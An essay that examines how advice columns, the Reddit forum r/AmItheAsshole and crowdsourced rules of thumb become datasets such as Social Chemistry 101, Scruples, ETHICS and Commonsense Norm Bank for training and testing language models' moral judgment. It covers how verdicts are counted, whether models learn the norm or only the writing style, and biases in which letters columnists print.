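# What Advice Columns and Crowdsourced Verdicts Encode When Used to Train Moral Judgment

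## What it means to learn moral judgment from advice and verdicts

A language model is a program that learns statistical patterns from very large amounts of text and uses them to write more text. People now ask these models questions they might once have asked a friend or a newspaper columnist, such as whether they may withdraw a wedding invitation or which of two sisters owes the other an apology. To make models answer such questions well, or to measure how well they already do, researchers need examples of everyday conflicts paired with someone's judgment of each. Much of the material they use comes from newspaper advice columns, a single forum on the discussion site Reddit, and people paid to write down what is acceptable and what is not.

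### Three kinds of source

In an advice column, a reader writes in with a problem and a columnist answers in print. *SOCIAL CHEMISTRY 101* (Forbes, Hwang and colleagues, 2020) collected headlines from Dear Abby, a long-running American column, including "Pushy Party Guests Make Themselves Too Much at Home". The headline writer blames the guests, by calling them "pushy", before the letter begins. Reagle (2025), in *A history of the advice genre on Reddit*, defines the genre by its venues, those "dedicated to anonymously seeking advice before an audience". The columnist therefore writes for many more people than the one who asked, but mostly tells that person what to do next and may not say who was at fault.

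The Reddit forum r/AmItheAsshole (AITA) exists to assign fault. Marc Beaulac, a photographer, started it in 2013 after a quarrel over an office thermostat. A narrator describes a conflict and asks who was in the wrong, and readers usually hear from no other witness. The rules, as Reagle records them, forbid requests for advice and tell commenters to "assign blame and pass judgment". *SCRUPLES* (Lourie, Le Bras and Choi, 2021) reproduces a typical post. The narrator opened the door to an insurance salesperson, said "Sorry, not interested" and shut it before the visitor could speak. A friend thought this rude. All seven votes that the dataset records for the post put the salesperson in the wrong.

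Commenters vote by writing one of five codes, and the code is their verdict.

| Code | In full | Who is at fault | Is the narrator at fault? |
|---|---|---|---|
| YTA | You're the Asshole | the narrator | yes |
| NTA | Not the Asshole | the other party | no |
| ESH | Everyone Sucks Here | both sides | yes |
| NAH | No Assholes Here | nobody | no |
| INFO | Not Enough Info | the post omits a detail that would decide it | open |

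NTA ("not the asshole") clears the narrator and blames the other party, as the definitions in *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) make explicit. A commenter who blames nobody should write NAH ("no assholes here"). NTA is easy to misread because in ordinary English the phrase doesn't blame anyone else. The New Daily (2024), an Australian news site, conflated the two codes when it explained the forum to its readers. Narrators may also ask about something they have not done yet, under the heading WIBTA ("would I be the asshole"), and commenters answer with the same codes.

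Annotators, whom researchers pay to write or label examples, make judgments without anyone having asked them for advice. Forbes and colleagues gave annotators one-line situations and had them write rules of thumb, which are one-sentence norms that join a judgment to an action, such as "It is rude to run a blender at 5am". The annotators had no story beyond that line and did not assign blame to a particular person. The sources overlap, because many of the one-line situations were themselves AITA titles or Dear Abby headlines. For the pushy party guests, one rule was "You should respect other people's property."

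### Four uses of a corpus

What a model can take from such a collection depends a good deal on what its developers do with it.

The least deliberate way to use advice and verdicts is as pretraining text. In pretraining, a model learns to predict each next word in an enormous quantity of writing, much of it from the web. Nothing in an AITA thread marks the verdict codes as more important to learn than the title, the story or the jokes, so the model gets better at continuing threads of this kind.

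Fine-tuning is a shorter round of training on chosen examples, each with a target. Here the developer makes the post the input and the verdict the target. Lourie and colleagues trained models to predict a post's label distribution, the share of commenters who chose each verdict. Forbes and colleagues trained theirs to write rules of thumb for situations not in the training data.

A corpus can also supply rewards. In reinforcement learning, the model writes an answer, something scores it, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A developer could score an answer by whether it agrees with the forum's verdict, or could train a second model on the verdicts to do the scoring. Unlike in fine-tuning, the model has no example to copy, so it can drift toward any way of answering that scores well, including ways no commenter used.

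When researchers use the corpus as a test, they score the model's answers against the verdicts and don't train it on them. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), a study of models that flatter their users, takes the top comment on each AITA post as a "proxy for ground truth". *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) includes instructions for a grader that sorts a model's free-form reply under YTA, NTA, "mixed" or "other". That grader could supply training rewards with little change, so a test based on a forum's verdicts could easily become a way to train a model on them.

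Using a corpus for one purpose can also interfere with using it for another. A model that saw a thread in pretraining may recall the verdict when a researcher later tests it on the same post. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, tried to limit this by using only posts from January to March 2025, too late to appear in many of the documented training collections. The effect of a flaw in the corpus also depends on how the corpus is used, since a flaw in a test misleads researchers about the model, while a flaw in a reward becomes part of how the model behaves.

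### Norms, social conventions and genre conventions

To be credited with moral judgment, a model would presumably have to learn norms from advice and verdicts. A norm is a shared standard by which people judge conduct right, wrong, acceptable or rude. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (2020) similarly describes norms as a group's rules for what is "appropriate, allowed, required, or forbidden", including rules against theft and rules about how close to stand when talking to someone.

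The blender case involves both a rule against waking the people you live with for no good reason and a rule that quiet hours in this apartment end at seven. The second looks like a social convention. The developmental psychologist Elliot Turiel distinguished moral rules from conventions by asking people whether an act would still be wrong elsewhere, or if someone in authority allowed it. On his account, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction* sets out at length, a moral rule holds regardless, whereas a convention is local and people can change it. The household could vote to end quiet hours at five, but a vote wouldn't make it fine to wake a sick roommate for fun.

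In *The Grammar of Society*, Bicchieri distinguishes conventions from social norms. A convention, such as a traffic rule, solves a coordination problem, in which each person mainly wants to do as the others do. A social norm often requires people to act against their narrow self-interest, as when someone who wants a smoothie now has to wait. People follow the norm on condition that they expect others to follow it too. Neither this distinction nor Turiel's between morality and convention is secure. The psychologists Richard Shweder and Jonathan Haidt objected to Turiel that people in non-Western cultures treat a far wider range of acts as moral than his focus on harm, justice and rights allows. Annotators working for Forbes and colleagues could label the same rule of thumb as both "Morality/Ethics" and "Social Norms".

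The border between norms and social conventions can stay blurred here, because both are standards for conduct, whereas a genre convention is a standard for writing. Miller (2015), a scholar of rhetoric, understands a genre as a typified response to a recurrent rhetorical situation, meaning that people who repeatedly face the same writing task settle into the same ways of doing it. AITA titles open with a fixed tag, and narrators put ages and genders in brackets. Some narrators choose a shocking title and follow it with an excusing story, so that a post titled "AITA for destroying my roommate's sleep?" turns out to be about making a smoothie. These conventions have no bearing on whether it is acceptable to run a blender at five in the morning, but they could still predict the verdict rather well.

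If a model does learn the norm, it has learned something about certain people. A descriptive judgment is a report of what some group thinks is right or wrong, not a claim about what is right or wrong. Lourie and colleagues place their work under descriptive ethics for this reason, and Forbes and colleagues call a rule of thumb a "descriptive cultural norm". A descriptive judgment also differs from a report of what people do. Bicchieri imagines a society in which many people condemn bribery but bribes are widespread. "Most people here pay bribes" describes behavior, "many people here condemn bribery" is a descriptive judgment, and "bribery is wrong" is a moral claim that neither of the others establishes. "Seven commenters blamed the salesperson" is likewise a descriptive judgment. According to the encyclopedia's entry on the moral/conventional distinction, even psychologists who have shown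 a judgment to be moral rather than conventional sometimes write as though they had shown it to be true.

### Facts, telling and verdict

We can test whether a model has learned norms or only the genre. Suppose a post consists of facts *f*, the events it reports, and a manner of telling *t*, which covers its order, tone, title and grammatical person. V(*f*, *t*) is the verdict that a judge, human or machine, gives on that post. *Author as Character and Narrator* (2023) similarly distinguishes the author of an AITA post as a character in the story from the author as its narrator.

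A model that has learned a norm should meet two conditions:

- V(*f*, *t*) = V(*f*, *t*′) whenever the two tellings carry the same information about the facts.
- V(*f*, *t*) ≠ V(*f*′, *t*) whenever the norm calls for different verdicts on the two sets of facts.

*Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) states the first condition in general form. Let *Z* be something that should not affect a prediction, and X(*z*) the text as it would have read had *Z* taken the value *z*, with all else fixed. A predictor *g* is counterfactually invariant to *Z* if g(X(*z*)) = g(X(*z*′)) for every pair of values. A model that answered NTA to every post would be perfectly invariant, so the test also needs the second condition. The proviso in the first condition also matters because a contemptuous tone, for instance, may be evidence of how the narrator treated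 the other person.

In an invented example, a nurse with early shifts runs a blender at five in the morning, separated from her roommate's bed by a thin wall. In one version, the roommate has asked her twice to stop, and she hasn't. In the other, the roommate agreed to the early blender when they moved in together, then threw it away without telling her. Most readers would probably say YTA to the first version and NTA to the second. The nurse can tell either version plainly and in chronological order, or she can give the same facts a shocking title and an excusing tone. Suppose one model has learned the norm behind these verdicts, while another has learned only that posts with shocking titles and excusing tones tend to get NTA and plain accounts tend to get YTA.

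| Facts | Telling | Model that learned the norm | Model that learned the genre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roommate asked twice, nurse carried on | plain | YTA | YTA |
| Roommate asked twice, nurse carried on | shocking title, excuses | YTA | NTA |
| Roommate agreed, then threw the blender away | plain | NTA | YTA |
| Roommate agreed, then threw the blender away | shocking title, excuses | NTA | NTA |

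All four posts together are enough to tell the models apart, but a corpus of real posts does not contain all four. Each conflict happened one way, and one party described it once. If the nurses who ignored their roommates tend to write plainly and the nurses who were wronged tend to choose shocking titles, the corpus consists almost entirely of posts like those in the top and bottom rows. Both models are always right on those posts, so a larger corpus of the same kind does not help tell them apart.

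Veitch and colleagues describe two mechanisms that could make the facts of a story correlate with how it is told. One is confounding, in which a common cause affects both. For example, people who are considerate at home may also write considerately. The other is selection. Suppose a dataset keeps only posts that drew many comments, and a plainly told post draws many comments only if the narrator did something outrageous. Plain telling will then correlate with YTA verdicts in the dataset even if it does not among all posts.

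There is a further difficulty, and it seems to me-less observers of the forum the more awkward one: the voters read the telling too.

[Correction to the line above, which came out garbled. It should read: "There is a further and more awkward difficulty: the voters read the telling too."]

Veitch and colleagues discuss a model that predicts how many users of a shopping site will vote a review helpful. On AITA, as on the shopping site, people vote after reading the text, so a narrator's manner may affect the verdict. If showing remorse earns a narrator more favorable votes, the forum's own V(*f*, *t*) changes with *t*, and a model that copies the forum faithfully will fail the first condition. Veitch and colleagues stress that the analyst must decide whether to call that dependence spurious. An analyst should keep it to forecast the forum's verdicts but remove it to learn the norm.

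Statistics on existing posts can provide evidence about whether a model's verdict would stay the same if a post were retold in a different manner, but they can't settle the question. Veitch and colleagues derive patterns that a model with this invariance must show. If only a common cause links manner and verdict, the model's answers should be independent of manner across the whole corpus. If only selection links them, and the link is purely spurious, the answers should be independent of manner among posts with the same recorded verdict. Researchers have to know which case applies, and a model can show the right pattern yet still change its verdict on individual posts when someone retells them. In *Results on Counterfactual Invariance*, Fawkes (2023) proves that this kind of independence puts no bound on how far a model is from being invariant.

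Hearing from only one party creates another problem. The New Daily quotes the forum as asking narrators for "both sides of the story", but the narrator writes both. If the nurse leaves out her roommate's two requests, the stated facts change, and a model that answers NTA passes the test as defined here, regardless of what the roommate would think. On the forum, a commenter who suspects an omission can write INFO and wait for a reply, which is no longer possible once the post is in a finished dataset.

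When a dataset lacks a second telling of the same conflict, researchers can write one. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva had a language model retell AITA posts, some of them in the third person, with instructions to keep the conflict the same. Two reviewers then read a hundred of the altered posts to check that the conflict was unchanged. This kind of test depends on someone judging that two tellings carry the same facts. That can be hard to judge even for a change from "I" to "the main person," because a reader of the original knows that the accused is the one speaking.

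## What each dataset takes from its sources

Between 2020 and 2022, researchers built four large datasets for teaching or testing everyday moral judgment. Yejin Choi and her colleagues at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI made Social Chemistry 101, Scruples and Commonsense Norm Bank. A separate team, with several members at the University of California, Berkeley, made ETHICS. All four contain text from AITA, but only Scruples and ETHICS contain the forum's verdicts. In the other two, annotators who never read the posts made nearly all the judgments.

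### Titles and headlines without the answers

For Social Chemistry 101, Forbes and colleagues first collected 104,000 one-line prompts, which they call situations, from four places.

| Source | Situations | What they took | What they left behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| r/confessions, a Reddit forum for personal admissions | 32,000 | post titles | the stories and the replies |
| AITA | 30,000 | post titles | the stories and the verdicts |
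| ROCStories, a collection of five-sentence stories by paid writers | 30,000 | single sentences | the rest of each story |
| Dear Abby | 12,000 | headlines | the letters and the columnist's answers |

The AITA titles came from data that Lourie and colleagues had already scraped for Scruples. Forbes and colleagues removed the opening tag ("AITA for") from each title and put the rest in the present tense, so that annotators saw an act rather than a question about blame. They chose sentences from ROCStories that were likely to mention two people. They also took every headline in the Dear Abby archive except holiday greetings, announcements and the like, for a total of 12,000.

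Social Chemistry 101 includes headlines from Dear Abby but none of her advice, and it has none of the forum's votes either. Its norms come from annotators who reacted to a headline and had to imagine the rest. For the headline about pushy party guests, one rule is that you should own up to breaking something, though the headline doesn't mention that anyone broke anything. Another is that it is rude to leave people out of a get-together, which seems to fit a different situation. Some headlines hardly describe a conflict, such as "Man With Breast Cancer Experiences Extra Stress". Annotators could mark a situation as unclear or disturbing and skip it, so the situations with the least context may also have the fewest rules.

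### The instructions as a genre

Forbes and colleagues gave annotators detailed instructions, with good and bad examples. The annotators wrote between one and five rules of thumb for each situation they took on. The resulting 292,000 rules average ten words each, and about 260,000 are unique.

The broadest instruction was to explain the basics of good and bad behavior as if to a five-year-old. For a person who doesn't want to take college entrance tests, an annotator could write that it is normal to find exams stressful, but not that research links sleep to test scores. Each rule also had to contain both an action and a judgment of it. If a wife tells her husband not to buy his dream boat, an annotator could write "It's mean to squash someone's dreams" but not "Boats are expensive." Rules could not be too narrow or too vague, so a rule for someone who didn't tip a cashier last Tuesday could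 not mention Tuesday or merely call cheapness rude. Rules for the same situation had to express distinct ideas. An annotator who had written that avoiding your chores is irresponsible could not add that doing them is responsible.

People who follow these instructions thousands of times produce a genre in Miller's sense. The rules they write tend to open with "It's okay", "It's rude" or "You should". Most use a timeless present tense and refer to "a friend" or "your spouse" rather than a particular person, and few include reasons.

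The instruction that a rule must make sense without its situation probably removes the most from the source material. In one example, a narrator is angry at a sister who skipped their father's funeral because of his criminal history. Forbes and colleagues give as a bad answer, in paraphrase, that the father had hurt his daughter and the narrator shouldn't judge her too harshly. An AITA commenter or a columnist might write exactly that, because it weighs what these people did to one another. The approved answer is that families may cut off a relative who commits serious crimes. Under this instruction, an annotator who had reached a verdict on the sister could not record it.

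Without a verdict, conflicts between rules stay unresolved. In one AITA title, the narrator wanted to uninvite a friend from a wedding for badmouthing the marriage. The annotators' rules were that people who pay for a celebration may invite whomever they like, that it is reasonable to withdraw an invitation from someone who is no longer a friend, and that withdrawing an invitation is tacky. All three are plausible, but the narrator would still not know what to do.

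Annotators then labeled the rules on twelve attributes, usually working on rules they had not written. For social judgment, they placed the judgment expressed in the rule on a scale from "very bad" to "very good", even when they disagreed with it. For anticipated agreement, they estimated what portion of people would agree, from almost no one to more than 90%. Agreement in Social Chemistry 101 is therefore one person's guess about everyone else, while AITA votes at least measure agreement among the people who voted.

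Experiments in the same paper give some evidence of how much of the rules is form. GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, wrote nothing resembling a rule of thumb until Forbes and colleagues fine-tuned it. They also trained a copy on only their own data, without pretraining, and asked people to rate from 1 to 3 how relevant its rules were to new situations.

| Source of the rules | Relevance to the situation (1 to 3) | Match between rule and its category label (0 to 1) |
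|---|---|---|
| Rules drawn at random from the dataset | 1.25 | 0.73 |
| GPT-2 trained from scratch | 1.37 | 0.68 |
| GPT-2 with pretraining | 2.53 | 0.75 |

The model trained from scratch wrote rules that fit a category such as "social norms" or "advice" nearly as well as the pretrained model's did, but its rules were little more relevant to the situation than rules picked at random. Training on 292,000 rules seems to be enough to teach a model what a rule sounds like, but the ability to choose a rule that suits the situation came largely from pretraining.

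### Counting the forum's verdicts

Lourie and colleagues note that crowdsourced text written for a dataset often contains accidental regularities that make models brittle, and that stories in books and newspapers misrepresent the situations people ordinarily encounter. For the main part of Scruples, they therefore kept whole AITA posts and took the judgments from the comments.

The researchers started with Reddit posts from November 2018 to April 2019, taken from the Pushshift archive. Automatic filters removed posts and comments that were deleted, very short or written by moderators. The researchers also checked samples of 625 posts and 625 comments by hand, and found that 56% of the posts and 21% of the comments should be removed.

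Some narrators edit their posts after reading the replies, and an edit can reveal the verdict. A bot on the forum copies each post as it first appeared, so Lourie and colleagues used the bot's copy and dropped any post if they could not find its copy. They then searched the comments for the verdict codes and counted each comment as one vote. They counted only top-level comments, which reply directly to the post, because people further down a thread often respond to each other.

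This left 32,766 posts with 626,714 judgments, an average of about 19 per post. The median is only eight, so a minority of busy threads supplies most of the judgments. In a thread with eight judgments, each commenter accounts for 12.5% of the label distribution.

The count leaves out commenters' reasons and the upvotes from readers who agreed with them. The search also missed some verdicts more often than others, finding 94% of the NTA verdicts in the hand-checked sample but 86% of the NAH verdicts and 78% of the INFO verdicts. INFO is rare, so its figure probably rests on about a dozen comments. Still, commenters who want more information may well ask for it without using the code, and the search would miss those comments.

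For Dilemmas, the second part of Scruples, Lourie and colleagues extracted short descriptions of actions from the post titles, paired them at random, and asked five annotators which action in each pair was less ethical. In one pair, all five judged telling a mother and grandmother to keep their toddler quiet in a library less ethical than putting parsley on a roommate's scrambled eggs. The judgments in Dilemmas are annotators' reactions to fragments of titles and don't draw on the forum's votes.

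### One post in both datasets

The post about the insurance salesperson, titled "Closing the door in a salespersons face?", shows how much the labels can differ. An annotator for Social Chemistry 101 would see only that title, cleaned up into a phrase. The rules in the table below are invented, but they follow the annotators' instructions.

| | Scruples | Social Chemistry 101 |
|---|---|---|
| What the judge reads | the whole post, including "Sorry, not interested" and the friend's objection | "closing the door in a salesperson's face" |
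| Who judges | seven commenters on the forum | a few annotators |
| What they answer | Who was in the wrong? | What rule of good or bad behavior does this bring to mind? |
| The label | other party 7, everything else 0 | "It's rude to close a door in someone's face." "It's okay to turn away a salesperson." |

A person can believe, without contradiction, that closing doors in people's faces is rude and that this narrator did nothing wrong, since the visitor had come uninvited and did get an answer. But a model trained on the first invented rule learns to call the act rude, while a model trained on the Scruples label learns to judge that the person who did it wasn't in the wrong.

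The difference also probably runs in a consistent direction. When a post has a shocking title but a story that excuses the behavior, annotators who saw only the title will tend to be harsher than the forum. Some annotators would have imagined an excuse, as in the second invented rule, so the size of the effect would have to be measured.

### Short scenarios and long posts in ETHICS

*Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) presented ETHICS, a set of more than 130,000 examples meant to measure what language models know about morality. Most of it tests ideas from particular moral theories. Its commonsense morality section combines about 10,000 short scenarios written by annotators with about 11,000 long posts from AITA. The task is to say whether the narrator clearly should not have done what the text describes.

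The short scenarios are one or two sentences long. Annotators on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, wrote them in pairs, one in which the narrator does something clearly wrong and one in which the narrator does not. Five other annotators relabeled each scenario, and it stayed in the dataset if at least four agreed. The researchers also required the scenarios in a pair to differ by only a few characters or words, whereas real AITA posts have no near-identical counterparts.

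For the long posts, Hendrycks and colleagues counted votes differently from Lourie and colleagues. They totaled the upvotes for each judgment across comments that clearly stated one, and set any negative total to zero. They then kept only posts with at least 100 votes and at least 95% agreement, which removed most of the forum's disagreement.

Counting comments and counting upvotes can give opposite verdicts for the same thread. Suppose, as an extreme case, that seven commenters write NTA and get one upvote each, while one commenter writes YTA and gets 200. The comments favor the narrator seven to one. The upvotes go against the narrator 200 to 7, and with nearly 97% agreement the post passes the filter as a clear case of wrongdoing. Counting comments records the opinions of people who wrote a verdict. Counting upvotes brings in a much larger and quieter group, who mostly vote on comments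 that are already visible and may be rewarding a good joke.

Hendrycks and colleagues also removed highly sexual or political posts and reduced the five verdict codes to "wrong" and "not wrong". They balanced the two labels, so the dataset no longer reflects how often the forum sides with narrators. In a sample from Scruples, 54% of individual votes blamed the other party and 30% blamed the narrator. To avoid giving away the verdict, Hendrycks and colleagues kept edited posts out of their test sets, but they don't mention doing the same for the training set.

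### How Commonsense Norm Bank merges the earlier sets

In *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) combined these and other datasets into Commonsense Norm Bank, which they describe as 1.7 million judgments. They used it to train Delphi, a model that answers questions about everyday conduct with short judgments such as "it's rude".

| Material in Norm Bank | Instances |
|---|---|
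| Social Chemistry 101, actions to judge | 971,620 |
| Social Chemistry 101, statements to accept or reject | 477,514 |
| Moral Stories, short narratives by annotators | 144,000 |
| Scruples, pairs of actions to compare | 28,296 |
| Social Bias Inference Corpus, online posts labeled for offensiveness | 28,242 |
| ETHICS, short scenarios | 20,948 |
| Total | 1,670,620 |

Social Chemistry 101 makes up 87% of Norm Bank. Moral Stories annotators wrote narratives around norms from Social Chemistry 101, so about 95% of Norm Bank derives in some way from rules people wrote for one-line prompts.

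Norm Bank's 1.7 million instances come from far fewer human judgments, because Jiang and colleagues used templates to turn each judgment into several instances. One of their examples starts from the rule that it is okay to change plans if there's a good reason. The action appears as a statement and as a question, each with and without the original situation, which was about getting angry at a spontaneous change of plans. All four versions have the answer "It's okay". Two more instances can come from the rule itself, since Delphi also learns to accept a rule and to reject its opposite. Jiang and colleagues produced the opposites largely by automatic substitution, such as turning "it is kind" into "it is rude". Forbes and colleagues had told their annotators not to write inversions because they add so little, but inversions make up roughly half of the statements to accept or reject in Norm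 Bank.

Some labels also changed meaning when Jiang and colleagues adapted ETHICS scenarios for Delphi. ETHICS labels each scenario either "clearly wrong" or "not clearly wrong". Jiang and colleagues drew Delphi's verbal answers for these scenarios from a list they had written. In their example, a narrator who used some food with permission gets "It's good", but most people would call that acceptable, which is a weaker claim.

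Two of Norm Bank's sources contain the forum's verdicts, so it takes some checking to tell whether any got into Norm Bank itself. Jiang and colleagues say that they used only the short scenarios from ETHICS. Their count of 20,948 is close to the size of the whole commonsense section, including the long posts, but 10,000-odd short scenarios would also give about that number, since each appears as both a statement and a question. *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, a later account of the project by Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, states that the long scenarios do not appear in Delphi's training data.

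The other possible route is Scruples. The later paper lists Scruples among the sources it unified, then sets it aside to concentrate on the rest. Norm Bank takes pairs of actions to compare from Scruples, which matches Dilemmas, the part that annotators labeled. The sizes also fit. Lourie and colleagues extracted 2,344 actions for development and 2,362 for testing and paired the actions within each set twice, which should yield about as many pairs as actions. Norm Bank has 2,340 and 2,360 pairs in the corresponding sets.

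So Norm Bank appears to contain no AITA verdicts. It has thousands of the forum's titles, along with rules that annotators wrote in response to them. People who describe Delphi as trained on Reddit's moral opinions are therefore mostly wrong about the training examples, although Reddit users did choose many of the subjects. However, Jiang and colleagues built Delphi on T5, a Google model already trained on a large amount of web text, and Norm Bank's records cannot show what judgments T5 had learned from that text.

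### Reddit text in pretraining

A model can also learn from the forum directly if its developers include Reddit threads in the pretraining text. Nobody then has to decide whether to count comments or upvotes. The model gets the story and the verdict codes along with the commenters' reasons, arguments and jokes. If the pretraining text includes the online Dear Abby archive, the model also gets the letters and answers that Forbes and colleagues left out of their dataset.

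A copy of a thread made weeks later also includes the narrator's edits, so a post may end with an apology for having been wrong, placed above the comments that prompted it. A model trained to predict the comments on such a page can infer the verdict from the edit without considering the conflict. The bot's copy of the original story may appear further down the page. Lourie and colleagues used hand-written rules to remove both the edits and the bot's copies, but a developer who wants only fluent text has little reason to do so.

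AI companies have paid for access to this material, including Google and OpenAI, which signed licensing agreements with Reddit in 2024. Insider Monkey's *Reddit (RDDT) May Walk Away From Google's (GOOGL) $60 Million-a-Year Deal*, an article on an investment site, puts the Google agreement at roughly $60 million a year and reports that Reddit might give it up. The complaint is that Google turns Reddit discussions into answers that people read without leaving Google, so Reddit loses visitors. The article describes only a possibility and is weak evidence of what Reddit will do.

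In August 2026, Reddit reported its quarterly results without announcing any new data licenses, and its shares fell 21%, according to The Straits Times' *Reddit stock rout on lack of AI deals* (2026). Quarterly revenue was $805 million, mostly from advertising. At $60 million a year, the Google license would bring in about $15 million a quarter, or under 2% of revenue. Reddit could afford to lose it, so its threat to leave is more believable than it would be from a company that depended on such deals.

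Even if the licenses lapsed, models already trained on Reddit text would keep what they learned from it, and older copies of the forum, like the archive behind Scruples, would still exist. The leading developers publish little about what their training collections contain, so it is harder to say how much of any current model's pretraining text comes from AITA. With Social Chemistry 101 or Scruples, though, an outsider can trace a judgment to the kind of person who made it and what that person had read.

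## Which letters an advice column prints and how the columnist answers

Several people shape an advice column before it can become training data. A reader writes a letter, the columnist or an assistant selects it, someone shortens it, the columnist replies, and an editor adds a headline. None of them is trying to collect a representative sample of conflicts or norms.

### From the mailbag to the page

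Women seem to write most of the letters. The Pudding's *30 Years of American Anxieties* (2018), a data-journalism project, collected more than 20,000 questions that Dear Abby printed between the mid-1980s and 2017, and estimates that about two-thirds of the writers were women. The evidence is thin. Abby reported in the late 1980s that about 70% of the people who answered her survey on infidelity were female, but they may not resemble the people who write to her about other subjects.

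Letter writers' ages vary with the column. Kanervo, Jones and White's *One Hundred Years of Advice* compared Dear Abby with Dorothy Dix, the pen name of Elizabeth Gilmer, whose column ran from the 1890s to about 1950. Many of Dix's letters came from young people who wanted to know whom to marry. In 1991, Abby's letters came more often from retirees and grandparents, many of whom wanted to give advice rather than get it. But the study used a few weeks of printed columns, so it could not show whether the difference came from who wrote in or from which letters the columnist chose.

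Andrew Stoner, who wrote a book about advice columnists and homosexuality, told Journalism History's *Stoner Podcast* (2022) that many letter writers are really making a statement and only phrase it as a question. Others embellish. In the 1920s and 1930s, readers of a Detroit News column wrote to the columnist and to one another under pen names such as Blossom and Connecticut Yankee. According to Bunk's *Even Before the Internet, We Forged Virtual Relationships — Through Advice Columns*, the anonymity let them take liberties with their life stories. Advice column readers, like AITA readers, usually get only one person's account.

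Most letters to advice columns are never printed. The Jewish Women's Archive's *Ann Landers* reports that Dear Abby's office received more than 55,000 letters in 1990. The Pudding's collection averages about 600 or 700 printed questions a year. If 1990 was an ordinary year and the collection is fairly complete, Abby printed a little over 1% of the letters she received.

She also had reason to pick unusual letters. Stoner agreed with his interviewer that a column's main audience is the curious public, not the person who wrote in. The letters The Pudding found include one about a husband who preferred his new pet monkey to his wife's bed and one from a woman who walked in on her husband of 23 years with her brother. Quarrels over dishes are far more common, but a columnist has little reason to keep printing them. A model trained on the archive would therefore get too many examples of rare conflicts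 and too few of routine ones, which matters if people mostly ask it about routine ones.

Newspapers then changed what the columnist had written. Stoner, who had edited advice columns at a newspaper, recalled that the staff would "chop up the replies" to fit the space. While researching his book, he found that some papers ran Ann Landers's full answer and others ran a shorter version of the same column, sometimes months apart. Landers also complained in print that some editors refused to run certain columns because of their topic. So two archives of one column can differ, with gaps on the subjects that local editors thought their readers shouldn't see. An editor short of space will presumably also cut a qualification before cutting the advice.

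At a newspaper, an editor usually writes the headline after reading both the letter and the reply, so "Pushy Party Guests Make Themselves Too Much at Home" may contain the columnist's conclusion or the editor's idea of it. The annotators for Social Chemistry 101 saw Dear Abby's headlines without the letters, and in some cases they were reacting to a conflict that the columnist or editor had already judged. The narrator of an AITA post, however, writes the title before anyone has judged the case. One precaution is to leave titles out. *Recognition Without Authorization* (2026), which compared models' relationship advice with replies on Reddit, gave the models only the body of each post because the forum's characteristic titles might set off genre-specific patterns.

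### What a reply looks like

In the survey *Internet advice*, the linguist Locher treats the advice column as its own text type and points out that columnists can give advice without using the verb "advise". They can give an order, ask a pointed question or make a joke.

Dear Abby's best-known reply is a joke. In 1972 a couple complained that two gay men had moved in across the street, and asked how to improve "this once respectable neighborhood". She answered, "You could move." Most readers will understand that she blamed the couple, but the reply never says so or states a norm, so a researcher who wanted to use it as a label would have to supply the verdict. Accounts of the letter also differ. Journalism History describes it as a complaint about gay neighbors and property values, while The Pudding quotes the couple's objections to the neighbors' guests, who included "blacks, whites, Indians".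 Only the second account suggests that Abby was also rebuking racial prejudice.

Kanervo and colleagues ran samples of Dix's and Abby's columns through a grammar checker and found that Dix's were about three times as long. Readability formulas put Dix at an eighth- to tenth-grade level and Abby at a sixth- to seventh-grade level. There were only two samples of Abby's column, from 1964 and 1991, but their results were close.

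A short reply leaves less room for reasons, and a columnist who gives none can look inconsistent. In one week of January 1949, Dix told one woman to sacrifice her happiness for her husband and children, and told another not to sacrifice hers by marrying a man she didn't love in order to support her brother. Kanervo and colleagues argue that both answers follow from the principle that marriage creates a duty to spouse and children that comes before duties to anyone else. If a dataset reduced each reply to "sacrifice" or "don't sacrifice", a model could learn this principle only by inferring it from many such pairs, and it might just as easily learn to associate mentions of children with "sacrifice".

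Much of Dear Abby is not advice about a conflict. In 1991 the column printed complaints about magazines with too many advertisements, warnings from parents whose children had drowned in buckets, and a reader's memory of watching Charles Lindbergh take off. Abby also asked lawyers to explain the term "attractive nuisance". She often gave an opinion and then invited readers to dispute it, so a later column could contain a better argument against her answer than she had given for it. Anyone who pairs each letter only with the reply beneath it will miss these later arguments.

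The columnist may not be a real person either. *The emergence of the identity of a fictional expert advice-giver* (Locher and Hoffmann, 2006) examines 280 questions and answers from a university health service's internet column. Professional health educators wrote the answers as "Lucy", and the study identifies seven recurring strategies that build her identity, beginning with her name. "Abigail Van Buren" is also a pen name, which Pauline Phillips began using in 1956 and her daughter Jeanne uses now. A model that learns to sound like Abby learns a persona that stays much the same while the author, and perhaps the advice, changes.

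### What people asked and how the answers changed

The Pudding reports that Abby's letters are almost always about other people, especially family, lovers, friends and coworkers. It looked closely at sex, religion and LGBTQ issues. Husbands' loss of interest in sex was among the most common sexual worries, particularly in the 2010s. In earlier years, readers were somewhat more likely to ask about abstaining before marriage. Questions about AIDS were much more frequent three decades ago than now, and letters about coping with sexual abuse became more frequent. Readers who wrote about religion often asked about behavior in places of worship, such as whether babies should be allowed in church.

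These findings are a limited guide to American worries, or even to the column. The Pudding's staff chose the three subjects and searched for them with lists of keywords, so the results don't show how much of the column each subject filled. They also analyzed only the questions. Evidence about columnists' answers comes mostly from close reading of much smaller samples. The answers below are among those that Journalism History and Kanervo and colleagues quote or describe.

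| Date | Columnist | Matter | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1940s | Dorothy Dix | Mothers of young children taking jobs | They should stay home, since raising children is a full-time occupation |
| 1957–58 | Martin Luther King Jr., in *Ebony*, magazine | A boy's attraction to boys | It is a "problem" that he acquired from his surroundings |
| 1976 | Ann Landers | Homosexuality | It is "a severe personality disorder" |
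| 1991 | Dear Abby | Mothers sent to the Persian Gulf War | Breaking up families is terrible, but the women volunteered |

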